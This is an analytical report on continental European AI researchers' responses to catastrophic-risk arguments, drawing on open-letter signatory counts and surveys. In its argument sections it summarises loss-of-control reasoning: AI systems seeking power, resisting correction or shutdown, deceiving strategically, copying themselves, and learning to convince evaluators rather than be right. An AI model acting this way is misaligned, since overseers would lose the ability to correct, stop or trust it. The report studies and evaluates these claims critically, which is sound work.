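# How AI researchers in continental Europe have responded to arguments about catastrophic AI risk

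## The risk arguments, the public statements and the research community in question

Since 2023, some of the best-known AI scientists and company heads have warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning very large and possibly irreversible harm, up to human extinction. The warnings came mostly from North America and Britain. Researchers in Germany, France and the rest of continental Europe have responded in different ways. Some signed the open letters, some call the subject science fiction, and some take the dangers of AI seriously but think that talk of extinction misdescribes them.

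Warnings about catastrophic AI risk rest on two main arguments. The misuse argument is that people with harmful aims could use a very capable AI system to carry them out. According to the loss-of-control argument, people could become unable to correct, stop or direct such a system. Public debate often conflates the two, but a researcher can accept either one and reject the other.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them in nearly all of them. Writers draw the boundary between the two in different places. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) defines AGI as the point where AI matches human abilities, whereas Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reserve the term for systems superior to humans in virtually every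 cognitive capacity, which others would already call superintelligence. People who disagree about whether AGI is near may therefore disagree partly because they define it differently.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The word also refers to research on that problem. Alignment differs from control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but developers might also keep an unaligned system in check with enough outside safeguards.

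### The misuse argument

General-purpose AI systems can find flaws in software, write code and explain laboratory procedures, all of which can also help an attacker. As the systems improve, a small group or a single person may become able to carry out an attack that once took a trained team, and among very many users a few will want to do great harm.

The early steps have good support. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and reports that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use such tools. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The argument is weaker on the step from helpful information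 to a working weapon. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how much material obstacles still hinder attackers, and they leave open whether attackers or defenders of computer systems will gain more.

In a more far-reaching version, a few people control an AGI that reliably does what they want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that these people could use it to take control of everyone else, covertly or by manipulating whole populations. This version is in tension with the other argument, because the plan works only if the system obeys. Better alignment lowers the risk that a system escapes its operators, but it may raise the risk that the operators do something terrible with it.

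### The loss-of-control argument

A model may end up with goals that differ from its developers' even if nobody has bad intentions. Developers train a model on examples and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict the result. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this happens. The feedback can reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, without making them right more often. The model can also learn the wrong lesson from good feedback. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead.

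A mistaken goal is harmless in an agent that walks to the wrong corner of a game. The usual argument that it would be dangerous in a much more capable system is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others call instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's goal, it is more likely to achieve it if it has more resources and if nobody switches it off or changes the goal. A system that plans well would therefore have reason to gather power and resist correction. If it were also better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, people might fail to stop it. Bengio and colleagues add that someone must have deployed the system with enough access to do harm, such as control over infrastructure or money, a condition that popular versions of the argument tend to leave out.

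The worry is old (Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both voiced it), and so is the resistance to it. One objection, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, is that extreme power is rarely worth seeking, because a moderate amount of resources serves most goals nearly as well and fighting humanity has drawbacks. They reply that these drawbacks would be small for a far superior system, and that some goals, such as "maximize pleasure" as opposed to "have fun tonight", have no natural stopping point. Another objection is that trained systems may not have a single overriding goal, only a bundle of habits that different situations trigger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that planning is so useful that any system worth calling AGI would probably be able to do it, and that a bundle of habits can include dangerous ones if training has rewarded them. They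 conclude only that the argument is credible, and they think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the central step in the risk argument. It objects that many writers assume or argue that if power would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent will in fact pursue it. Much of the dispute seems to be about this inference, and philosophy alone probably will not settle it.

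Experiments have not settled the question either. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that a system might need in order to escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a grade for the evidence rather than a probability. For most properties, they found positive evidence from artificial tests, but those results may not carry over to real use. The two available studies of self-copying had conflicting results. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the three public statements below, so hostility to the risk arguments is an unlikely explanation for the modest grade. The grade may also understate the risk, because the systems studied date from mid-2025 at the latest and were already a generation behind when the paper appeared,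 and because a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities might itself be irresponsible.

According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts who dismiss the risk think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, while others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A professor who tells a newspaper that extinction does not worry her could mean either, or that she has more urgent things to worry about.

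### Three statements, three demands

Most researchers encountered these arguments in short public texts that they were invited to sign. The Future of Life Institute, a US-based campaign group, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the "pause letter", on 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The letter stated that the pause did not apply to AI development in general. Much of the rest proposes ordinary regulatory measures, such as new authorities, tracking of large computing resources, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

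The letter's reasons are just as mixed, ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might one day replace us. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said that people who regard AGI as hype could still support the letter, and acknowledged that not every signatory agreed with everything in it. Institute staff had drafted the text with a few experts and heads of AI organisations, and everyone else saw it only when asked to sign. Some early names were false because the letter leaked before the institute had its checks in place. A genuine signature therefore shows that the person supported a temporary halt, but little about why. The companies did not stop, and according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

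Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence "extinction statement" (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. It contains no measures or deadline and is not addressed to anyone in particular, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it without committing to stop building larger models. According to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, its purpose was to make the most severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously.

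The sentence also put off people who were not indifferent to the risk and might have agreed with a longer text. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, did not sign it, but he wrote that same week that he favoured reducing any risk and was prepared to work on it himself. He objected, in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, that the signatories had described no concrete way in which extinction could happen, and so left the public alarmed, with nothing to do about it.

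The "superintelligence statement" is the most drastic of the three. The Future of Life Institute launched it on 22 October 2025, according to AFP, and it calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition has no end date and would be lifted only when both scientists broadly agree that developers will build such systems safely and keep them under control, and the public strongly supports the project. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist and a signatory, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

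Someone can agree with one of these texts without agreeing with the others. A person alarmed by disinformation could sign the pause letter and still think extinction far-fetched. Someone who takes extinction seriously could sign the 2023 sentence but reject any halt, perhaps because safety research needs strong models to study. Someone who believes the public should have a say before companies build machines smarter than everyone might support the 2025 prohibition, yet have no opinion on the power-seeking argument and no objection to training today's models.

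### Who the researchers are

In this report, a continental European researcher is someone of any nationality who does AI research at an institution on the European mainland or in the Nordic countries. This definition excludes the United Kingdom.

Most AI researchers in continental Europe work in universities or publicly funded institutes. Germany has the Max Planck Society, with an institute for intelligent systems in Tübingen, and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). France has Inria, the national institute for digital science and technology, and the CNRS, which covers all the sciences. Two networks connect many of these institutions. CLAIRE, now called CAIRNE, began with three researchers, whom DFKI's *CAIRNE* lists at Leiden, Oslo and DFKI. It joins more than 500 research groups, laboratories and institutions in 39 countries, according to Elettra Sincrotrone Trieste,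 an Italian member. ELLIS concentrates on machine learning and dates from 2018. Cyber Valley's *ELLIS inaugurates 30 research units at leading institutions across Europe* (2020) lists Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck institute in Tübingen as a co-founder. ELLIS's *Strengthening Europe's Leadership in AI through Research Excellence* counts over 2,300 members, 701 of them fellows and scholars, at 52 sites. These figures give a sense of the field's size, but they are a poor basis for calculating what share of it signed a letter, because one network counts groups and the other counts people, and at least 12 of CAIRNE's countries are outside the European Union.

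In 2023 continental Europe had no frontier laboratory of the American size. The three companies whose chiefs headed the list of signatories to the extinction statement had their headquarters in San Francisco and London, and Mistral AI in Paris was only just starting. As late as February 2026, two leaders of CAIRNE argued in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) that Europe still lacked a single large public centre on the model of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The Future of Life Institute aimed its pause at what it called "a very small pool of actors", which rarely included professors in Tübingen or Paris, so they could sign without having to stop a training run of their own. Researchers who wanted Europe to catch up also had a reason to dislike a halt, whether or not they thought the risk was real.

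Some people do not fit the definition neatly. Cristianini is Italian but works at the University of Bath, so he falls outside it. The American Michael I. Jordan falls inside it because he was a full-time researcher at Inria in Paris when Cerf (2026) interviewed him for *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. In that interview, he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term". But he formed his views over a long career at Berkeley, so it would be odd to treat them as typically French.

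Yann LeCun is harder to place because he is French and a constant presence in the French debate, but in 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta, an American company whose leaders did not sign the extinction statement. He has since left for his own company, AMI Labs, and Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is not worried about the risk. Dina (2026) notes in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that AMI is building what he calls world models as an alternative to large language models, which he considers a dead end. He may well be right, but he also has a commercial stake in that view. He is best treated as an influential voice in the French debate, with his employer named, and not as representative of researchers in France.

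It is also hard to decide whether to count ethicists and lawyers as AI researchers. They often speak on AI in the press and in parliaments, and some know the risk arguments better than most engineers do. Their statements are good evidence about the public debate but weaker evidence about what the people who build and test AI systems believe. Existing labels do not reliably identify researchers. The Center for AI Safety divided its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and put Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award winner in computer science from Grenoble, in the second group.

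### What each kind of evidence can show

A signature shows that a named person endorsed a particular text on a particular date, but not why they did so or what those who did not sign think. A survey can capture the views of people who never speak in public, if enough continental Europeans answered and they resemble those who did not. Interviews, hearings and essays give researchers' reasons in their own words, though journalists and committees choose whom to ask. The positions of institutes and networks, and the grants that funders award, show what organisations were willing to back with their name or money, which may not match what their members think. The record of the EU's AI Act can show which arguments reached lawmakers and what ended up in the text, but a clause that matches a researcher's argument did not necessarily come from that researcher.

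## Who signed: open letters counted by country and institution

On the day the extinction statement appeared, TNW's *AI poses 'risk of extinction,' warn European tech luminaries* (2023) reported that a "sizeable proportion" of the signatories came from Europe. Its three examples were Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind in London; Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia; and Geoffrey Hinton, who is British but spent much of his career in Toronto. None of them does AI research at a continental institution. The claim could still be right, and anyone can check it by counting the signatories, whose names are public.

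### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety published a job title and an institution with almost every name, and listed AI scientists separately from other notable figures. A person counts for a country, whatever their nationality, if the center calls them an AI scientist and their entry gives a current or emeritus post at a university or public research institute there. Two professors who also have company jobs, in Czechia and Finland, count as academics. Karl Tuyls is left out because his entry names Google DeepMind, Liverpool and Leuven, which don't place him in a single country.

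By this rule, 34 AI academics at institutions in 15 continental countries signed. Germany has eight. France, Spain, Sweden, Belgium and Portugal have three each, Austria and Italy two each, and seven other countries one each. Switzerland has none, although it has two of Europe's strongest technical universities. These figures cover only the names displayed above the list's "Show More" button, so the complete list may be longer.

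A raw count favours big countries. Dividing by the number of AI researchers in each country would be ideal, but the best simple substitute is the country's 2023 population, in round figures.

| Country | AI academics who signed | Inhabitants (millions) | Signatories per 10 million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8 | 84 | 1.0 |
| France | 3 | 68 | 0.4 |
| Spain | 3 | 48 | 0.6 |
| Sweden | 3 | 10.5 | 2.9 |
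| United Kingdom | about 20 | 68 | 2.9 |
| Canada | 19 | 40 | 4.8 |
| United States | about 60 | 335 | 1.8 |

Signatures per inhabitant are a crude measure, because some countries employ far more researchers per head than others, which probably explains part of Sweden's lead over Spain. The counts are also so small that one more Swedish signature would have raised Sweden's rate by a third. Germany's rate is more than twice France's, but if academics in both countries were equally likely, per inhabitant, to end up on the list, chance alone would give Germany at least eight of the two countries' eleven names about one time in five. The list is therefore weak evidence that German researchers worry more than French ones.

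All 34 continental signatories work in the European Union, which comes to fewer than 0.8 per 10 million inhabitants, roughly a quarter of the British rate. That difference is too large to be due to chance. It could come from different opinions, more AI research per head in Britain, or closer contact between British researchers and the people collecting signatures.

The names on the list cluster by university, which gives some support to the last explanation. Ten of Canada's 19 signatories were at the University of Toronto, Hinton's university, and nine of the 20 British ones were at Oxford or Cambridge. Five of the eight German signatories worked at two universities: Hector Geffner, Holger Hoos and Ansgar Steland at RWTH Aachen, and Frank Hutter and Abhinav Valada in Freiburg. The other three were Sven Behnke in Bonn, André Platzer in Karlsruhe and Joachim Weickert at Saarland University.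 Colleagues may share an opinion for good reasons, but signatures that come in groups are weaker evidence about a country than the same number of independent decisions would be.

The best-known signatories in Germany are probably Hutter, who heads the ELLIS unit in Freiburg, and Hoos, who has publicly explained why he signed. The three in France were Simon Thorpe of the CNRS in Toulouse, Vincent Corruble of Sorbonne University and Mounîm El-Yacoubi of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Signatories in Spain and Sweden include José Hernández-Orallo in Valencia and Alessandro Saffiotti in Örebro. No signatory lists the Max Planck institute in Tübingen, DFKI or Inria as an affiliation.

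The label "AI scientist" is applied loosely. Only two of the 34 entries, those for Hutter and for Christoph Lampert at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, give machine learning as the person's field. The group also includes a professor in Zagreb's faculty of economics and a medical physicist in Patras. Some computer scientists, including Stefan Tai at TU Berlin and Sifakis in Grenoble, are instead listed among the other notable figures. Reclassifying those two would change the counts little, bringing France to four and Germany to nine.

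That second category contains roughly 45 more academics from the continent, so people from outside AI outnumber those inside it. Many are physicists or psychologists. Five are philosophers, including Simon Friederich in Groningen and Antonio Diéguez in Málaga, but none is a professor of law. The group also includes Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers in Gothenburg. Very few signatories came from continental companies. One was Torsten Reil, co-chief executive of the defence company Helsing.

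TNW was half right. Continental academics make up about a quarter of the roughly 130 AI academics who signed from continental Europe, Britain, the United States and Canada. That is a sizeable share, but small for a region with more people than the United States.

### The pause letter

For the pause letter, the order of Germany and France is reversed. Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) reproduces the best available list, an early one from March 2023. It has 1,341 numbered entries, including a few duplicates, and most people further down are not academics. The list does not label AI scientists, so the count includes senior academics whose self-description or established reputation places them in AI, robotics or computer science. The results are less precise than those for the extinction statement.

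France has about twelve such signatories, Belgium nine, Spain seven and Germany six. The whole continent has roughly 60. Counted the same way, the United Kingdom has about a dozen and the United States about 40. Continental academics therefore outnumbered American ones on this list, but Americans far outnumbered them on the extinction statement.

Several of these signatories ran large institutions. Carles Sierra directed the Spanish national research council's AI institute near Barcelona and was president of EurAI, the European association of national AI societies. Mateo Valero directed the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Luc De Raedt headed the AI institute at KU Leuven, and Luc Steels had founded the AI laboratory at the Free University of Brussels. The signatories in France included Raja Chatila and Malik Ghallab, both senior researchers in robotics and planning, as well as Sifakis and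 Marc Shapiro of Inria. Four of the six from Germany were again in Aachen (Geffner and Gerhard Lakemeyer) or Freiburg (Hutter and Josif Grabocka). The other two were Weickert and, in Dresden, Markus Krötzsch.

About a dozen entries mention a EurAI fellowship or award. EurAI's president signed near the top of the list, so word may have spread through the association's fellows, many of whom made their careers in logic, planning or robotics rather than in the machine learning behind GPT-4. This is a guess based on the pattern of names, but it would explain why older researchers in Spain, Belgium and Portugal are more prominent than the big machine-learning groups.

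The continental academics on the list from outside AI included about a dozen physicists, philosophers such as Friederich and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft, and lawyers such as Silja Voeneky in Freiburg and Georgios Gounalakis in Marburg. Signatories from industry were scattered across companies and included the head of the Swedish firm Kognic, an adviser at the Dutch bank ABN Amro, and Patrick van der Smagt, a machine-learning researcher at Volkswagen.

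The 1,341 entries are a small part of the total. Reuters counted more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*), and the Future of Life Institute now gives 31,810. The early names are still the most useful for a count by country and institution, because the institute personally approached hundreds of researchers before publication.

Eleven of the 34 continental AI academics who signed the extinction statement were already on this early list, including Hutter, Geffner, Weickert, Corruble, Hernández-Orallo and Saffiotti. More may have signed the pause letter later. Because of this overlap, adding the two counts would overstate the number of worried researchers.

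### The two calls of 2025

The superintelligence statement has by far the most signatures, but they are the least informative about researchers. It had 32,214 soon after the launch, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while another of the institute's pages gives 134,015. The institute's index dates the statement 22 September 2025, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms that the public launch was a month later.

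None of these totals is broken down by country or profession, so they cannot show what share of academics signed. The first eight names on the front page were Yoshua Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell, Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck and Susan Rice. The first three are AI researchers, and none works in continental Europe. The organisers clearly wanted broad public support more than a list of experts, which is reasonable for a text that makes public consent a condition of going ahead.

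The Global Call for AI Red Lines is more informative. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations in September 2025 (Global Call for AI Red Lines press release, 2025), and the French Center for AI Safety was among the organisations behind it. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. The text on its site also makes a loss-of-control argument, warning that many experts expect meaningful human control to become harder to exert in the coming years. But the call is for international rules, which a signatory could support without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

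Roughly 35 to 40 AI and computer-science academics at continental institutions signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. This is an estimate because many entries in its list of individual signatories give no field. Italy has the most, with about nine, followed by France with about eight and Germany with about six. The signatories in Italy include Dino Pedreschi and Fosca Giannotti, both in Pisa. Those in France include El-Yacoubi, as well as Andreas Herzig and Rufin VanRullen of the CNRS. Those in Germany include Katharina Morik, who held the chair for AI in Dortmund and co-founded the Lamarr Institute, and Martin Mauve, who directs an AI centre in Düsseldorf. Another signatory is Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna, one of the chairs of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

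Many other signatories do different work. They include Anne Alombert, a philosopher at Paris 8, and the lawyers Paul Nemitz of the College of Europe and Marta Cantero Gamito of Tartu. Olivier Grisel, a core developer of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn who works for the French company Probabl, also signed. Further down, the list includes many French teachers, students and designers, as one would expect if a French organisation did much of the recruiting.

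Side by side, the three lists that allow a count look like this.

| List | Continental Europe | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, early list (March 2023) | about 60 | about 12 | about 40 |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | 34 | about 20 | about 60 |
| Red Lines call (September 2025) | 35 to 40 | about 5 | about 15 |

Continental academics were well represented among the signatories of texts that asked for rules or a halt, but less so on the one-sentence statement about extinction. This may be because many of them accept the case for regulating powerful AI but dislike the language of extinction. Differences in the organisers' contacts would explain it equally well, since an American centre collected the names for the extinction statement and a French one helped with the Red Lines call. The lists alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but the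 second is strong enough that the table shouldn't be treated as an opinion poll.

### Letters that pull the other way

Researchers who distrust the warnings have also signed open letters, but these rarely deny catastrophic risk outright. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit. The signatories argued that openness and broad access make AI safer, and disagreed that only tight proprietary control can protect the public. They included Yann LeCun, then at Meta.

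The signatories of Mozilla's statement disagreed with the pause letter mainly about remedies. Publishing models helps if the chief danger is that a few companies will control a powerful technology, but it may make things worse if the chief danger is misuse or a model escaping control, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. It would be a mistake to count the signatories as people who reject catastrophic risk, since a researcher who took that risk seriously could still sign if she thought outside scrutiny would reduce it by more than free access increased it.

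The other counter-letter is more sceptical in tone. In a budget speech in May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that AI had once seemed likely to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year". On 10 November the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group in Dublin, published a letter from 73 scientists asking her to withdraw the claim (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later, Shrishak and Birhane put the number at more than 200 scientists and scholars in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025).

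The letter, quoted at length in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025), calls von der Leyen's claim "unscientific and inaccurate". Its signatories had learned from documents the Commission disclosed that she relied on the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI, whose statements they regarded as marketing. They asked her to assess companies' claims carefully and seek impartial scientific advice, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

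This is a good argument against relying on forecasts from people who profit from them, but a weaker one against the forecast itself, since a company head with a commercial motive can still be right about what his engineers are building. Even if later progress proves the prediction right, that wouldn't show she had good grounds for making it in May 2025. The letter also doesn't settle anything about catastrophic risk. Someone may think human-level reasoning is decades away and still want governments to prepare for it, and the misuse argument doesn't depend on human-level reasoning.

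MLex says the first 73 signatories came from Europe, the United Kingdom and North America, which is too broad for a count by country. Kris Shrishak, who promoted the letter, works in Dublin, outside the continental group. The letter shows that organised scepticism exists among people who study AI and its effects, but not that it is more common on the continent than elsewhere. Its 200 signatories are not comparable with the 34 on the extinction statement, because the letter was open for signature while the statement's signatories were invited. Other letters, and an op-ed in *Le Monde* in November 2023, were aimed at the negotiators of the AI Act.

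### Invitations, false names and mixed motives

Who gets asked strongly affects who signs. Two months after the pause letter, its signatories received an email asking them to "join Hinton, Bengio and Amodei" in supporting the extinction statement. It was sent on 19 May 2023, eleven days before the statement was published, according to a press article in Upcarta's *Why are the people who pushed for artificial intelligence now signing so*. Researchers who had not signed the first letter were less likely to hear of the second in time. This helps explain why eleven names appear on both lists. An early decision by one well-connected colleague could also influence both.

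The false early names on the pause letter included LeCun's. Readers in the forum thread *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* noticed that his name had appeared briefly before the organisers deleted it. The version that Career Settler copied still contains errors. It gives an Elias Sundqvist the same biography, word for word, as the former US senator Timothy Wirth, lists Craig Peters of Getty Images twice, and includes a John Smith without any description. Few such errors affect known professors, because their colleagues would notice. They matter more for the large totals, and may partly explain why some early accounts report 50,000 signatures while the institute's final figure is 31,810.

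The Center for AI Safety required signatories to confirm their email address, which stops casual forgeries. The Leiden Declaration's *Signatories*, a list of more than 4,400 people who supported a text on mathematics and AI, goes further by marking names with either a verified email address or an ORCID, an identifier that distinguishes researchers who share a name. Counting academics by country would have been much easier if the AI letters had used ORCIDs.

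For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They wrote to 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of those who replied. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University in Texas, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Respondents mentioned misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and careless engineering, and they shared a feeling that companies were moving too fast.

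Saffiotti, the professor in Örebro, told Struckman and Kupiec that he wanted to alert the public and politicians to the dangers of "uncontrolled development and use of LLMs" (large language models). He did not mention extinction there, but he later signed the extinction statement too, so his modest reason for signing the letter did not rule out a graver concern. Struckman and Kupiec wrote their study for a university course, three quarters of the people they contacted did not reply, and most of those they quote work outside continental Europe. Even so, their small sample is enough to show that not everyone who signed the letter feared the end of humanity.

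Being cited in a letter is even weaker evidence of agreement than signing it. Four experts complained to Reuters about how the pause letter had used their research, and other critics accused the Future of Life Institute of prioritizing imagined apocalypses over present harms.

These counts are small even compared with the membership of ELLIS alone, so nearly all AI researchers on the continent signed none of these texts. This doesn't show that they disagreed. Almost all AI researchers in the United States didn't sign either, and it would be wrong to count them all as sceptics. People leave letters unsigned because nobody asked them, they dislike one sentence, they never sign petitions, or they think a public institute should stay out of campaigns. Samwald signed the pause letter in 2023 and the Red Lines call in 2025, but does not appear among the names counted for the extinction statement.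 Morik is on neither of the 2023 lists examined here, but she signed in 2025, which suggests that her earlier absence was not a sign of opposition.

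## What surveys of AI researchers show about Europeans

Most AI researchers on the continent signed none of the open letters, so evidence of their views has to come from other sources, such as surveys. Several surveys of AI researchers since 2012 have included questions about catastrophic risk, but only two give a figure for any group of Europeans. One figure is for 26 people in Greece, and the other is for all respondents who took their first degree in Europe, wherever they work now.

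### A Greek association in 2013

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, the 100 most cited authors in the field, participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI in Thessaloniki, and participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

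On average, the Greek researchers gave the worst outcome a 6% chance and the most cited authors gave it 8%, compared with 18% among participants in the Thessaloniki conference and 24% among those in the Oxford ones. The Greek group was also the most hopeful, giving the best outcome a 31% chance. Its median estimate for when such machines would have a 50% chance of existing was 2050, the same as the most cited authors'.

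Only 26 of the association's roughly 250 members replied. The most cited authors, many of them American, sent 29 replies. With so few replies, the gap of two percentage points between the groups is not meaningful. People who had travelled to a conference about AGI or the philosophy of AI gave catastrophe two to four times the probability that these two groups did. They also knew who was asking, because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences.

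### The 5% median

The most detailed figures come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to nearly everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague so that it would not attract mainly people with strong views on risk. Responses came from 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses.

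Respondents who were asked about extinction got one of three versions of the question, each about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent could therefore give a high answer without expecting everyone to die.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
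| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median was 5% for Europe and North America and 10% for Asia. It was also 5% for both academics and people in industry.

Respondents count as European here if they took their undergraduate degree in Europe. A German who studied in Munich and now works in California is included, but someone who studied in Beijing and now runs a laboratory in Zurich counts as Asian. Michael I. Jordan, the American at Inria, would count as North American. There is no separate figure for Britain. The European median therefore describes a different population from the researchers who work on the continent, and it is hard to guess whether their median would be higher or lower. It might be higher because continental laboratories employ many people who studied in Asia, or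 lower if Europeans who worry about AI tend to move to London or San Francisco.

The mean in the first row is three times the median, which matters a lot for any comparison. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.4%, almost the same as in the survey. Half of them think the risk is small, and a few think it is very large. The spread reported by Grace and colleagues implies that at least a quarter of the real respondents to this question answered 19% or more.

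A newspaper that reports "5%" hides those people, while one that reports "16%" makes the typical researcher sound far more worried than he is. Two regions could also share a median of 5% although one of them had twice as many very worried researchers. Grace and colleagues give no regional means for the extinction questions, and no numbers of respondents by region, so nobody can check this from the paper. Medians are blunt in another way, too. People like round numbers, and when most answers near the middle are 5 or 10, a modest shift of opinion can either leave the median where it was or double it. The Asian figure may look more different than it is. (Respondents who had studied in Asia also expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than the others did, which could explain some of a real difference.)

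### Whether the numbers mean anything

In the table, the median probability of extinction from losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI by any route. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups were random and large, so differences between them probably don't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine.

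Question wording affected other answers even more. The aggregate forecast for when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but for every *occupation* it was 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of other rare events.

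Who is asked affects the answers as much as how the question is worded. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard that had come to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Among the 89 people who answered twice, the median was 50% before the event and 70% about an hour later. Their question also assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, but most of the difference from 5% must be due to who attended.

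The survey by Grace and colleagues may have had a similar but milder problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that it may have had an alarmist bias. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that also funds AI safety research, paid for the survey, and 85% of the people who received the invitation did not answer. However, the invitation revealed little about the survey's content, and the researchers found no large effect when they checked whether non-response had skewed the results. A moderate bias is possible, but if nobody in the field saw any risk, it seems unlikely that bias alone would lead more than 40% of respondents to answer "10% or more".

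O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty, and leaves them no room to describe the danger in their own terms. Thilo Hagendorff, who studies AI in Stuttgart, also objects to numerical estimates of extinction risk.

This is a convincing objection to reading 5% as a measurement of the danger. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. But it is a weaker reason to stop asking for numbers, because a researcher who calls the risk "small" may mean one in ten or one in a million, which have very different implications for policy. The objection also has less force when comparing groups. Europeans and Americans answered the same questions, so wording that inflates everyone's estimate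 raises both medians and leaves the comparison roughly intact, unless the two groups react to it differently.

### What worries researchers most

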